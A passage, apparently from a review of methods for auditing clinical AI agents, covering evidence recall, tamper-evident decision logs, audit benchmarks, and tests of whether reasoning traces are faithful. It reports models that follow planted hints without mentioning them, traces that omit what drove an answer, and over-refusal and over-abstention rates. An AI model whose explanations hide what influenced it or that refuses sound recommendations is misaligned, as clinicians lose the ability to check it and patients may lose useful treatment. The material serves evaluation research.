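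Evidence recall measures omissions. It needs a list of the recorded findings that matter for the recommendation, which clinicians should write before they see the trace. For this man, they list six: breathlessness on lying down, swollen ankles, the ejection fraction, the heart rhythm, kidney function (which affects the choice and dose of drugs) and a discharge letter about a bleeding stomach ulcer six weeks ago. The trace reports the first three correctly, gets the rhythm wrong and omits the other two:

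evidence recall = required findings reported correctly / required findings = 3/6 = 0.50

A system can have perfect evidence precision and still miss the finding that should decide the treatment. Suppose another man has the same history, but his ECG does show atrial fibrillation, and the trace leaves out the claims about weight and BNP. The record supports all seven remaining factual claims, so evidence precision is 1. The system recommends a blood thinner, and every citation for that recommendation is accurate. But no agent opened the letter about the bleeding ulcer, which should make a doctor weigh the risk of another bleed before prescribing the drug.

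Recall is now 4/6, or 0.67. If the agents also reported his kidney function, recall would rise to 0.83, but the most dangerous omission would remain. Evaluators should therefore mark in advance which findings could change the treatment, then name every finding the agents omitted.

### What the log must contain

An outsider can do this check only if the hospital has kept more than the final trace and the current record. Staff add results and correct notes after the system has run, so the current record may differ from the one the system used.

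| What to log | What an outsider can establish with it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they stood during the run | Whether the BNP result was available at 14:10 |
| A pointer from each claim to its source | Which report and measurement the 30% came from |
| Model and prompt versions | Which ECG agent ran, and whether its instructions suggested a diagnosis |
| Tool results | Whether the ECG software reported atrial fibrillation or the agent misquoted it |
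| Each agent's original finding | Whether the synthesis turned "possible" into "definite" |
| Overruled dissent | Whether an agent objected to the blood thinner, and on what evidence |
| Human edits | Whether a doctor corrected the recommendation before signing it |

Without the last item, an evaluator could credit the system with a doctor's correction.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for AI assistants that arrange care, such as a transfer to a nursing facility. The assistant proposes an action, and separate rule-based software checks it against the hospital's policies. The software can approve the action, return it for revision, or block it and pass it to a person.

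ClinGuard writes a decision record for every proposal. It contains the patient data at the time, the evidence consulted, the rules and their versions, the rejected options with reasons, the verdict, and the people who must sign. In the worked example, the assistant proposes sending a patient's papers without a required screening form, so the software returns the proposal. The record also shows that the assistant rejected one facility because nobody had verified that it could provide the care needed, and another because it was outside the insurer's network.

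ClinGuard uses hashes to make tampering visible. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The system hashes the patient data before the assistant proposes anything, so an auditor can tell whether someone later added a result such as the 15:30 BNP. Each log entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An administrator could still delete the newest entries, or replace both the log and the software that verifies it. The design therefore calls for regularly sending the latest hash to an outside witness and giving oversight staff a read-only copy. A hash can't show that an entry is true, so if an ECG agent wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, the log would preserve the mistake.

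ClinGuard supervises a single coordinating assistant, so a hospital with a team of agents would also have to log each specialist agent's original finding. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a log built for a team. The system advises on brain tumours and has agents for scans, tissue samples, molecular tests, guidelines and treatment plans. Each agent submits individual claims to a shared ledger, each with the identifiers of its supporting evidence, the period it covers, a confidence score and any claims it conflicts with.

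The agents can add conclusions but can't alter the source evidence or the pointers to it. If a pathologist amends a diagnosis, the new report takes precedence and the old one stays in the history. The system also stores both when an event happened and when someone documented it, so an auditor could distinguish the breathless man's tracing from the cardiologist's later reading. The ledger rejects circular support, where a claim serves as evidence for itself. It keeps conflicting claims active until newer evidence replaces one of them or the system qualifies or defers it, and the chair agent must preserve disagreement in the final note. TumorBoard's list of what it records for each run includes models, prompts, retrieved documents, messages and changes to the ledger, but not clinicians' edits. ClinGuard does log the human reviewer's choice in an escalated case.

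Neither system has run in live care:

| Design | Tried on stored or invented cases | Proposed or not tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| ClinGuard | The rule checks, decision record and chained log, using stored hospital records and computer-generated patients | Sending actions to a commercial hospital record system; a trial at Duke University's hospitals; any benefit to patients |
| TumorBoard | The whole system, and a version without the ledger, on 360 cases from public data and expert-written descriptions | Clinical use; the unalterable pointers and double timestamps apart from the rest of the ledger |

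In ClinGuard's bench test, the researchers planted 500 faults in proposals based on MIMIC-IV records, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data. The software caught 87.4% of them. But it approved none of the transactions in the test, partly because the stored records lacked required forms. The test therefore shows that the checks can detect planted faults, but not how often ClinGuard would approve a sound proposal.

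TumorBoard's results support using the ledger. When the researchers removed it, the share of recommendations with linked evidence fell from 92.7% to 84.1%, and the rate of agreement without support rose from 2.5% to 7.9%. However, the paper gives different results for two versions that it describes as lacking only the final safety check, and it doesn't explain the difference. One had an F1 of 0.741 for recommended actions and made harmful recommendations in 6.8% of cases, while the figures for the other were 0.776 and 11.7%. The full system had an F1 of 0.772, so its reported advantage of 3.1 points depends on which version it is compared with. A more direct test of either log would be to ask an outside auditor to reconstruct several decisions from it, including some that went wrong.

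### Audit questions over long records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) measured something close to evidence precision and recall on 750 cases from MIMIC-IV. Clinicians wrote 25 audit questions, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients. One question is whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, an agent has to establish the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), find every later value in those 48 hours, and use the time the scan was done rather than the time it was ordered.

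The agent must answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". In the kidney question, a patient with no creatinine result after the scan belongs in the third category. A patient on long-term dialysis belongs in the fourth, because the usual thresholds don't apply. Each of the 16 systems tested is one language model with tools, not a team of specialists. The scores cover the verdict, the evidence and the willingness to abstain:

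| Measure | What it counts | Range | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Exact matches among the four answers | 65.3–76.1% | GPT-5.5 |
| Defect-free accuracy | Correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut | 53.1–71.3% | GPT-5.5 |
| Claim precision | Claims that the cited evidence supports | 86.9–97.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Finding coverage | Required findings that the report addresses | 60.4–84.3% | Claude Opus 5 |
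| Over-commitment | A yes or no where the reference answer abstains (lower is better) | 21.3–55.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Over-abstention | An abstention where the reference answer is yes or no (lower is better) | 7.3–16.5% | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

Finding coverage is a slightly looser measure than evidence recall, because a finding counts as covered if the report merely addresses it. The false claim of atrial fibrillation would probably count as addressing the breathless man's heart rhythm.

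The system with the highest claim precision, GPT-5.6 Sol, still left out 23% of the required findings. Claude Opus 5 left out 16%, but 12% of its claims lacked support. Among unsupported claims, those that couldn't be verified from the cited source were three to five times as common as those the source contradicted. The systems with the highest claim precision were not the most accurate overall, so an evaluator can't rely on well-supported claims instead of checking the verdict.

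The prohibited shortcuts include treating a billing code as proof of a diagnosis and treating the time of an order as the time of a procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy falls from 72.7% to 57.9% when verdicts that relied on a shortcut no longer count.

In one case, the decisive finding was that a test result was missing. A patient with liver disease was confused and had fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid can cause confusion, and doctors test for it by drawing a sample with a needle. The record contained no such test, so the correct answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven said there was no infection. The three systems that answered correctly would have received full marks from an evaluator who checked only verdicts, but they met none of the criteria for a sound investigation.

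The reference answers come mostly from AI. Three models voted on each case using the full marking criteria, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three differed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with the majority in 64 of 70 cases. They worked from the models' reports instead of searching the record themselves, so they were unlikely to notice a finding that all three models had missed. Two of the voting models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems under test. GPT-5.5 was also the only judge of claim precision and finding coverage. Chatrath and colleagues had it regrade the same reports and got stable scores, but this doesn't rule out errors that it makes consistently.

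### A rule-based checker for tumour-board recommendations

A language model isn't the only possible judge. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, built a checker from fixed rules. It reviews recommendations of the kind that a molecular tumour board makes when it matches a cancer drug to the mutations in a patient's tumour. The checker doesn't read a reasoning trace. It extracts the mutation, the proposed drug and the patient's condition from a case summary, looks for evidence linking drug and mutation, and checks for missing information. It then assigns one of four labels:

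- Supported: the evidence fits, and the necessary information is there.
- Partially supported: the drug fits the tumour, but something about the patient calls for an oncologist's review, such as very poor general health.
- Unsupported: the evidence doesn't fit the mutation or the type of cancer.
- Insufficient information: a critical item is missing, such as the stage of the disease.

The test used 500 invented cases of lung cancer, 300 of them with a planted problem. The checker labelled 91.2% correctly, compared with 74.0% for the most accurate of eight set-ups that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. The largest difference was on the 60 partially supported cases, of which the checker mislabelled 6.7% and the language models mislabelled 83.3% to 100%.

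Ashrafi and colleagues call this failure over-refusal, but the term is misleading because it covers two opposite mistakes. The most accurate GPT-4o set-up never used the "partially supported" label correctly. It was too cautious with 29 of the 60 recommendations, which it rejected as unsupported, and it approved the other 31 without the necessary warning. A hospital needs the two numbers separately, because rejecting a recommendation could deny a patient a useful drug, while approving one without the warning could expose a frail patient to harm.

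The comparison also favours the rules. The same researchers designed the labels, the evidence database and the checker, so the rules check for the features that define the correct answers. When the researchers removed five groups of mutations from the database, the checker's accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%. The checker still caught all the planted safety violations, but it marked many sound recommendations as lacking information. These errors are cautious, but a hospital would have to update the database as new drugs appear. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

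Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the reference labels. One matched the reference on all 50 and the other on 34, a kappa of 0.55. They nearly always agreed about clearly wrong recommendations. Their disputes were mostly about the middle ground:

- In seven cases, one oncologist required information about general health and earlier treatment, while the other thought the molecular evidence was enough.
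- In three, they differed over an approved drug that may not be the best choice for the mutation.
- In two, they differed over whether a patient in poor health could tolerate the particular drug.

The second oncologist used "insufficient information" for only one of the ten cases with that reference label. The oncologists disagree about how much evidence a decision needs, so finding another passage in the record can't settle such disputes. An evaluator should therefore ask separately whether the evidence supports the drug, whether the information is complete and whether a doctor should review the case.

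### Replaying a work-up one step at a time

Claim-checking examines what a system wrote. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a single decision agent that writes no reasoning to check. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as the tests that could be ordered next, and a program with fixed rules acts on those probabilities. The log contains the question, the information available at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule the program applied.

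The researchers ran Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, while a language-model agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on the model behind it. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient, and the language-model agent took more than 90.

After each test result, the researchers also asked the system for the probability of every disease under consideration. One patient had upper abdominal pain shortly after gallbladder removal. At first the system gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The correct diagnosis was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Its probability rose from 0.05 at the start to 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can use these probabilities to find the early mistake and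 the result that corrected it.

In one run, the system was confident about 269 of the 546 patients and wrong about four of them. In each of the four, its confidence jumped after one imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. The researchers then removed that report and repeated the diagnosis:

| Recorded diagnosis | Decision2Care's diagnosis | Diagnosis without the report |
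|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Inflamed gallbladder | Still wrong |
| Inflamed gallbladder | Gallstones without inflammation | Correct |
| Inflamed gallbladder | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Inflamed gallbladder | Blood in the abdomen | Correct |

The pancreatitis case is a real example of evidence that was accurate but left out a decisive result. The radiologist had described the ultrasound as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, so a citation of that report would have passed a claim-level check. But Decision2Care had never requested the patient's pancreatic enzymes, although the record contained a result for one of them, lipase. When the researchers added that result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough for the system to refer the case to a clinician.

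In the last case, Decision2Care diagnosed bleeding, while the benchmark's answer was the disease that had led to the patient's gallbladder removal. This may not be an ordinary mistake, because the report of a CT scan taken the day after the surgery described bleeding.

Removing a report after an error is found shows that the diagnosis depended on the report, but not that the system should have ignored it. Among the 303 patients with a CT report, accuracy fell by 24.4 percentage points when the researchers removed those reports. A reviewer who finds the influential report still has to judge whether the radiologist was wrong, whether the system gave the report too much weight, or whether another test was missing.

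Evaluators could use the same approach with a team of agents. For the breathless man, they would save the case after each agent's finding and run the synthesis each time to get a provisional diagnosis. If the blood thinner first appeared after the ECG agent's report, the reviewer would know to check the tracing. This would not test whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer, which is a separate task.

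Replay is harder with language models, which are slower and need several runs at each point because their answers vary. The extra questions should also go to a copy of the saved case, as in Decision2Care, because an agent that has committed to a provisional diagnosis may stick to it.

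## Testing whether the written reasoning drove the answer

Replaying a case one step at a time shows which report changed the diagnosis, but not whether the system's written reasons led to its answer.

Suppose the trace for the breathless man reads, "Breathlessness on lying flat, swollen ankles and an ejection fraction of 30% indicate heart failure." A cardiologist would accept the argument, and all three findings are in the patient's record. But a paramedic had written "heart failure?" at the top of the notes. The system diagnoses pneumonia when the evaluator deletes that remark, but still diagnoses heart failure when the evaluator restores it and deletes the three findings instead.

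The trace is plausible, because it makes sense to a reader, and grounded, because the record supports its facts. It isn't faithful, because it omits the paramedic's remark, which determined the answer. The diagnosis happens to be right, but if another patient's paramedic guesses wrong, the system may write an equally convincing argument for the wrong disease.

### Four changes and what each should do

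Reading a trace more carefully can't reveal this problem. The evaluator has to change something and see whether the answer moves as the trace implies:

| Change | Example | What a faithful trace implies |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a reason | Remove the ejection fraction | The system can no longer diagnose a *reduced* ejection fraction |
| Change a cited fact | Raise the ejection fraction from 30% to 60% | The same diagnosis disappears, and the drugs chosen for it change |
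| Insert a misleading hint | Add "the family doctor suspects pneumonia" | The diagnosis stays the same, or the trace says that the doctor's opinion changed it |
| Reword harmlessly | Replace "swollen ankles" with "ankle swelling" | Nothing changes |

The evaluator should write down the expected result before making each change, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Reruns of the unaltered case again serve as a control.

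An evaluator can delete or change a fact in the patient's record to test whether that fact affects the answer. To test whether a written reasoning step affects the answer, the evaluator can edit the trace instead and have the model continue from the edited version. The results can differ because a model may use the ejection fraction in the record without needing its own sentence about it.

### Blacking out the evidence for each step

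Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. These are closed models, so outsiders can't inspect their internal workings. For each question, a model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then asked the question again with one quotation blacked out at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

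The other 90% may still have influenced the answer. If a question contains three signs of heart failure, for example, a good doctor would give the same answer with any one of them removed. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a lower bound.

They also conclude that the removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the stated reasons were often irrelevant to the answers. But this conclusion compares two rates with very different bases. ChatGPT originally answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. The published figures imply that a typical removal spoiled about 5% of the correct answers and repaired about a third of the wrong ones, or roughly 4.6 spoiled and 2.6 repaired per 100 questions, so the removals did more harm than good. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

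The hint test gave clearer evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. A model may reasonably trust a statement in its instructions, so following the hint is not in itself unfaithful. But ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. A clinician who read an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

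Placing the correct answer in position B in every worked example in the prompt was a subtler influence, and the models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but there was almost no influence to report. A hint test is informative only about cases in which the hint changes the answer.

### When correct answers look less faithful

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models and used three measures:

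- explanation stability, which is how similar the reasoning is across ten runs of the same question
- causal faithfulness, which is the share of the concepts cited by the model whose removal from the question changes the answer
- perturbation stability, which is the share of three rewordings that leave the answer the same

In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart, and the mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose the option "low parathyroid hormone". It kept that answer when the researchers removed the jaw and palate findings from the question, but changed it when they removed the heart defect. Three of the five concepts it cited passed the test, for a score of 0.60.

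Two of the three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are the model's conclusions rather than findings in the newborn. The case as printed doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. One of the three rewordings also changed the answer, but it seems to have replaced the description of the jaw and palate with "distinct facial features", which is not a harmless change. Clinicians should check edits like these before the evaluator runs them.

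Across all six models, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The average score was 0.212 when the answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

There are two less worrying explanations. One is redundancy again, since easy questions tend to contain several clues that point to the same answer. Scores did rise with difficulty. The other is that a model is often unsure of its wrong answers, so almost any edit can change them. The results for rewording give an idea of how large this effect might be:

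| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had cited. Some of the concepts that passed the test for causing the answer may therefore have passed by chance. The comparison is rough, because rewording alters the whole question, while removing a concept alters only a few words. A better control would remove an equally long passage that the model had not cited.

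The study also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap can't establish that two models reasoned differently, because repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts.

### Editing the trace itself

Both of these studies edited the question, not the model's reasoning. A trace is easier to edit when it consists of separate observations. *Med-Agentic* (Zhou, Sheng and Shen, 2026) describes a model that diagnoses medical images and writes its trace in labelled segments, each with one observation, such as the colour or margin of a lesion. An evaluator could delete one segment, or replace it with its opposite, and have the model answer again. Deleting segments irrelevant to the diagnosis would show how often the answer changes merely because the trace was edited.

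If a diagnosis stayed the same even when the written observations contradicted it, the model might be relying on the image instead. Correcting a false observation in the trace would then probably not correct the diagnosis.

Unfaithful reasoning can't be detected from accuracy alone. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model trained with rewards for both correct answers and faithful use of evidence. Without the faithfulness rewards, the fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 28.5%, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

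### Removing one specialist's message

A team of agents can make this kind of test more conclusive. When an evaluator deletes a sentence from a single model's trace, the model still has the record that the sentence came from. In a team, the synthesis step may receive information about the ECG only through the ECG agent's message. If the evaluator removes that message from the saved run and repeats the synthesis, the step no longer has that information.

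Earlier tests with false findings measured whether the synthesis catches mistakes. To test faithfulness, the evaluator compares the result with the reasons that the synthesis gave. Each message can be removed, or reversed from "atrial fibrillation" to "normal rhythm", with a harmless rewording as the control. With three specialists, there are only seven combinations of messages to remove, so the evaluator can try them all and deal with redundancy directly. For the breathless man, five of the eight runs might give these results:

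| Messages removed | Diagnosis | Blood thinner? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Heart failure, reduced ejection fraction | Yes |
| ECG | Heart failure, reduced ejection fraction | No |
| Notes | Heart failure, reduced ejection fraction | Yes |
| Echocardiogram | Heart failure, type unknown | Yes |
| Notes and echocardiogram | No heart failure | Yes |

The ECG message determined the blood thinner and had no effect on the diagnosis. If the trace cites the irregular rhythm as a reason for diagnosing heart failure, that part is unfaithful. The notes and the echocardiogram each support heart failure on their own, so removing only one message at a time would have missed the role of the notes.

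The test works only if the removed information can't reach the synthesis step another way. Some systems give that step the full record, and agents often repeat one another's findings. The evaluator therefore has to rerun every agent that read the deleted message, not only the last step.

Even a clean result covers only the exchange between agents. Suppose the ECG agent wrote "atrial fibrillation, because there are no P waves", which are the small waves that normally come before each heartbeat. Removing the message removes the blood thinner from the recommendation, so the synthesis correctly gave the ECG finding as its reason. But the ECG agent's model may have reported atrial fibrillation because the beats were uneven, without using the P waves at all. The message would then accurately record what the agent passed on, but not how it reached the finding. To test how the agent reached it, the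 evaluator has to alter the tracing and run the ECG agent again.

No published clinical study appears to have removed or reversed a specialist agent's own message and compared the result with the system's stated reasons. Three come close:

- *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* added outside suggestions to simulated consultations but left the specialist's own messages in place.
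- *HeartAgent* removed whole agents. Without its generalist, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the top three fell by an average of 9.5%, and without its reviewer by 4.9%. These averages show that the agents are useful but not which patients' diagnoses depended on them.
- You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built interventions into the system itself. Specialist agents edit the patient's findings, for example by negating or replacing one, and measure how far the probability of a diagnosis falls. They edit the case, not one another's messages.

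In the last study, the agents ran on a small Llama model and edited the findings that seemed most important to their diagnosis. Where the diagnosis stayed the same, its probability fell in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Comparing these results with the effect of editing unimportant findings would show how much of that fall any edit would cause.

One of its published cases would suit a message test well. A man had fluid in his lungs after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. The lung specialist agent first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, then switched to the correct diagnosis, that the brain injury had caused the fluid. You and colleagues credit the switch to the neurosurgeon agent and another clinician agent, which had pointed to the timing of the injury. But the lung specialist agent had also seen the results of the edited cases. Rerunning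 the discussion without the neurosurgeon agent's message would help to show which of these changed its diagnosis.

### What physicians can judge from a trace

You and colleagues also had two physician co-authors compare 12 pairs of traces. One trace in each pair came from the multi-agent system and the other from a single model that reasoned step by step. The two diagnoses in a pair were either both right or both wrong, so the physicians couldn't prefer one trace just because its answer was correct.

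The physicians trusted the multi-agent trace more in 16 of their 24 judgements and the single model's trace more in four. They also rated the multi-agent traces higher for logic and usefulness, but reported factual errors in nine of their 24 assessments of them. These ratings are useful because a clinician has to follow an argument before checking it, and the physicians could identify missing alternatives, invented facts and dangerous advice. However, the comparison is imprecise because it included only 12 pairs.

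The traces the physicians read were summaries that the system had written of its agents' discussion. A summary can make a confused debate look orderly, and the physicians could not tell whether the reasons in it had decided the outcome.

Rubrics make such ratings more consistent by defining what each score means. Medical teachers use one called IDEA to mark trainees' written reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports that, on a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.53 to 0.64 with IDEA and 0.84 with a revised version. Neither figure comes from marking language models. The review also cites a study in which models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety, a difference that an unweighted average would hide.

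The same three researchers propose their own rubric in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). It scores seven domains from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, the handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Safety-critical errors get a separate flag so that good scores elsewhere can't cancel them out. Nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric. Jiang and colleagues use the word "expressed" because a score describes the response and is not evidence of the process that produced it, which they say only a separate intervention test can examine.

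Their review found only one clinical study that had run such a test, by Afolabi and colleagues. Bolla and colleagues also ran one, so there are at least two, but both used exam questions, not patient records.

### Do reasoning traces explain anything?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written step-by-step reasoning (its "chain of thought", or trace) is not an explanation of its answer unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful trace: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the trace must include every critical cause, and the steps must be sound. They cite an experiment in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%, while the models' explanations never mentioned the order.

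They think the design of language models makes such failures likely. A model does many calculations in parallel and may have several routes to the same answer, but its trace is a single sequence of sentences. In one of their examples, a model works out that the square root of 144 is 12, and deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the trace doesn't change the answer, perhaps because the model had also memorised it. Of 35 recent medical papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, they found 14 whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

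Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to an earlier version of this argument. They accept that some traces are unfaithful but do not think the hint test proves this. They argue that a short text has to leave things out, and that a trace that omits the hint may still accurately describe the reasoning it includes, which would make it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

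Part of their evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question and c the trace that the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint added and c_h the trace that the model then writes. The probability of the hinted answer is p:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hint for the breathless man is "the family doctor suspects pneumonia". With the original record and trace, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises this to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but supplying the trace that the model wrote under its influence gives 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. Even if that trace never mentions the family doctor, it raises the probability of pneumonia, so it influences the answer rather than merely justifying it afterwards.

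Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models and all three sets of general questions when the hint was a professor's opinion. They also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more traces hardly raised that chance.

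The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to list every influence, only the critical ones, and Zaman and Srivastava recommend combining several tests. They mainly disagree about how to judge a trace that omits an influence large enough to change the answer. Calling that trace incomplete makes little practical difference to a clinician, who sees one trace rather than 16 and can't question the family doctor's guess without knowing that the system relied on it.

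Barez and colleagues also concede that traces may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs its written steps to reach the answer. This gives some reason to expect more faithful traces from a long diagnostic work-up than from an exam question, but that would need testing on real records.

Faithfulness also varies too much between models for the results of one study to generalize. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave hints to 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 general questions. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method, as three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

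A keyword search in that study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A hospital that saves only the final explanation may therefore discard the text where the model acknowledged what influenced it.

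## Deciding which cases go to a clinician

Clinicians don't have time to delete findings and rerun the system before acting on each recommendation. Software can estimate which answers are likely to be wrong and pass those cases to a clinician, which is called escalation. Letting the system handle only the remaining cases is called selective handling.

The system gives every case a confidence score, keeps the cases above a threshold, and escalates the rest to a clinician. The evaluator reports the share of cases in each group and the system's accuracy in each, measuring accuracy on the escalated cases before a clinician corrects them. Suppose a system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. It keeps 50 patients, 49 of them correctly diagnosed, and escalates the other 50, 41 of them correctly diagnosed. Its accuracy is 98% on the kept cases and 82% on the escalated ones, and 9 of its 10 errors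 go to a clinician. If the confidence score were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would be about 90% in both groups. Accuracy on the kept cases means little without the share kept, because a system could reach 100% by keeping one easy case.

### Signals of confidence

Evaluators have at least five signals to choose from, and each can be high when the answer is wrong:

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
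|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to the words it wrote | A wrong diagnosis can have a very predictable wording |
| Hedging language | How often words such as "possible" and "may" appear | A model can write assertively with little evidence |
| Stated confidence | The percentage the model writes beside its answer | The percentage is generated text too, and may hardly vary |
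| Agreement among agents | How similar the agents' findings are | Agents that share a model often share its mistakes |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Whether the system gives the same answer each time | The system can make the same mistake every time |

In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which patients with a brain haemorrhage would later suffer a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain. Its stated confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong, though its low-confidence predictions were wrong more often.

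The value of repeated runs depends on the model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports that with Gemini-3-Pro, the correlation between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.35 with five runs to about 0.51 with 15. With GPT-4o, the correlation was not significant at any number of runs.

### An agent on the hospital's own computers

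Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues compared several of these signals on one system in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (*Nature Medicine*, September 2026). The system runs entirely on local computers, so a hospital can control both the patient data and the model version. A physician agent questions a simulated patient, which is another language model that has the real patient's main complaint and history. The physician agent also requests examination findings, blood tests and scan reports, and within ten turns it gives one diagnosis and a reasoning trace.

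The main test used 551 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had pneumonia, a pulmonary embolism, a urinary tract infection or one of the four abdominal diseases in the benchmark by Hager and colleagues. The best local model, Qwen-3.5, diagnosed 90.0% of the cases correctly, and GPT-5.2, running in the cloud, diagnosed 90.7%, a difference of about four cases. On the 2,400 abdominal cases, Qwen-3.5 scored 83.8%.

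Zhang and colleagues also added a critic agent, which ran on the medical model MedGemma. The physician agent could ask the critic to look for weaknesses and dangerous alternatives before submitting a diagnosis. With GLM-4.5-Air as the physician agent, accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. The difference, about seven cases, is too small to show that the critic lowered accuracy, but the critic did not improve it overall. The researchers therefore left the critic out of their confidence tests, which also used GLM-4.5-Air.

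Physicians reviewed 181 of the 551 cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent and which from the record. They accepted both diagnoses in 81.8% of the cases they reviewed, and only the agent's in another 4.4%. These percentages don't describe the full set of cases, because the researchers added patients with the less common diseases to the sample. It included all 29 patients with pneumonia, the disease on which every model did worst.

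In 167 of the 181 cases (92.3%), the language model that graded the diagnoses matched the physicians' judgment of whether the agent's diagnosis was valid.

### Five runs and a threshold of 0.90

To measure agreement across runs, Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times, turned each diagnosis into an embedding, and averaged the similarity of all ten pairs. Suppose four runs on the breathless man give "heart failure" and one gives "pneumonia". Six pairs match exactly. If the other four have a similarity of 0.4, the score is:

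(6 × 1 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.76

This score separated right diagnoses from wrong ones best, with an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.747 for token probability.

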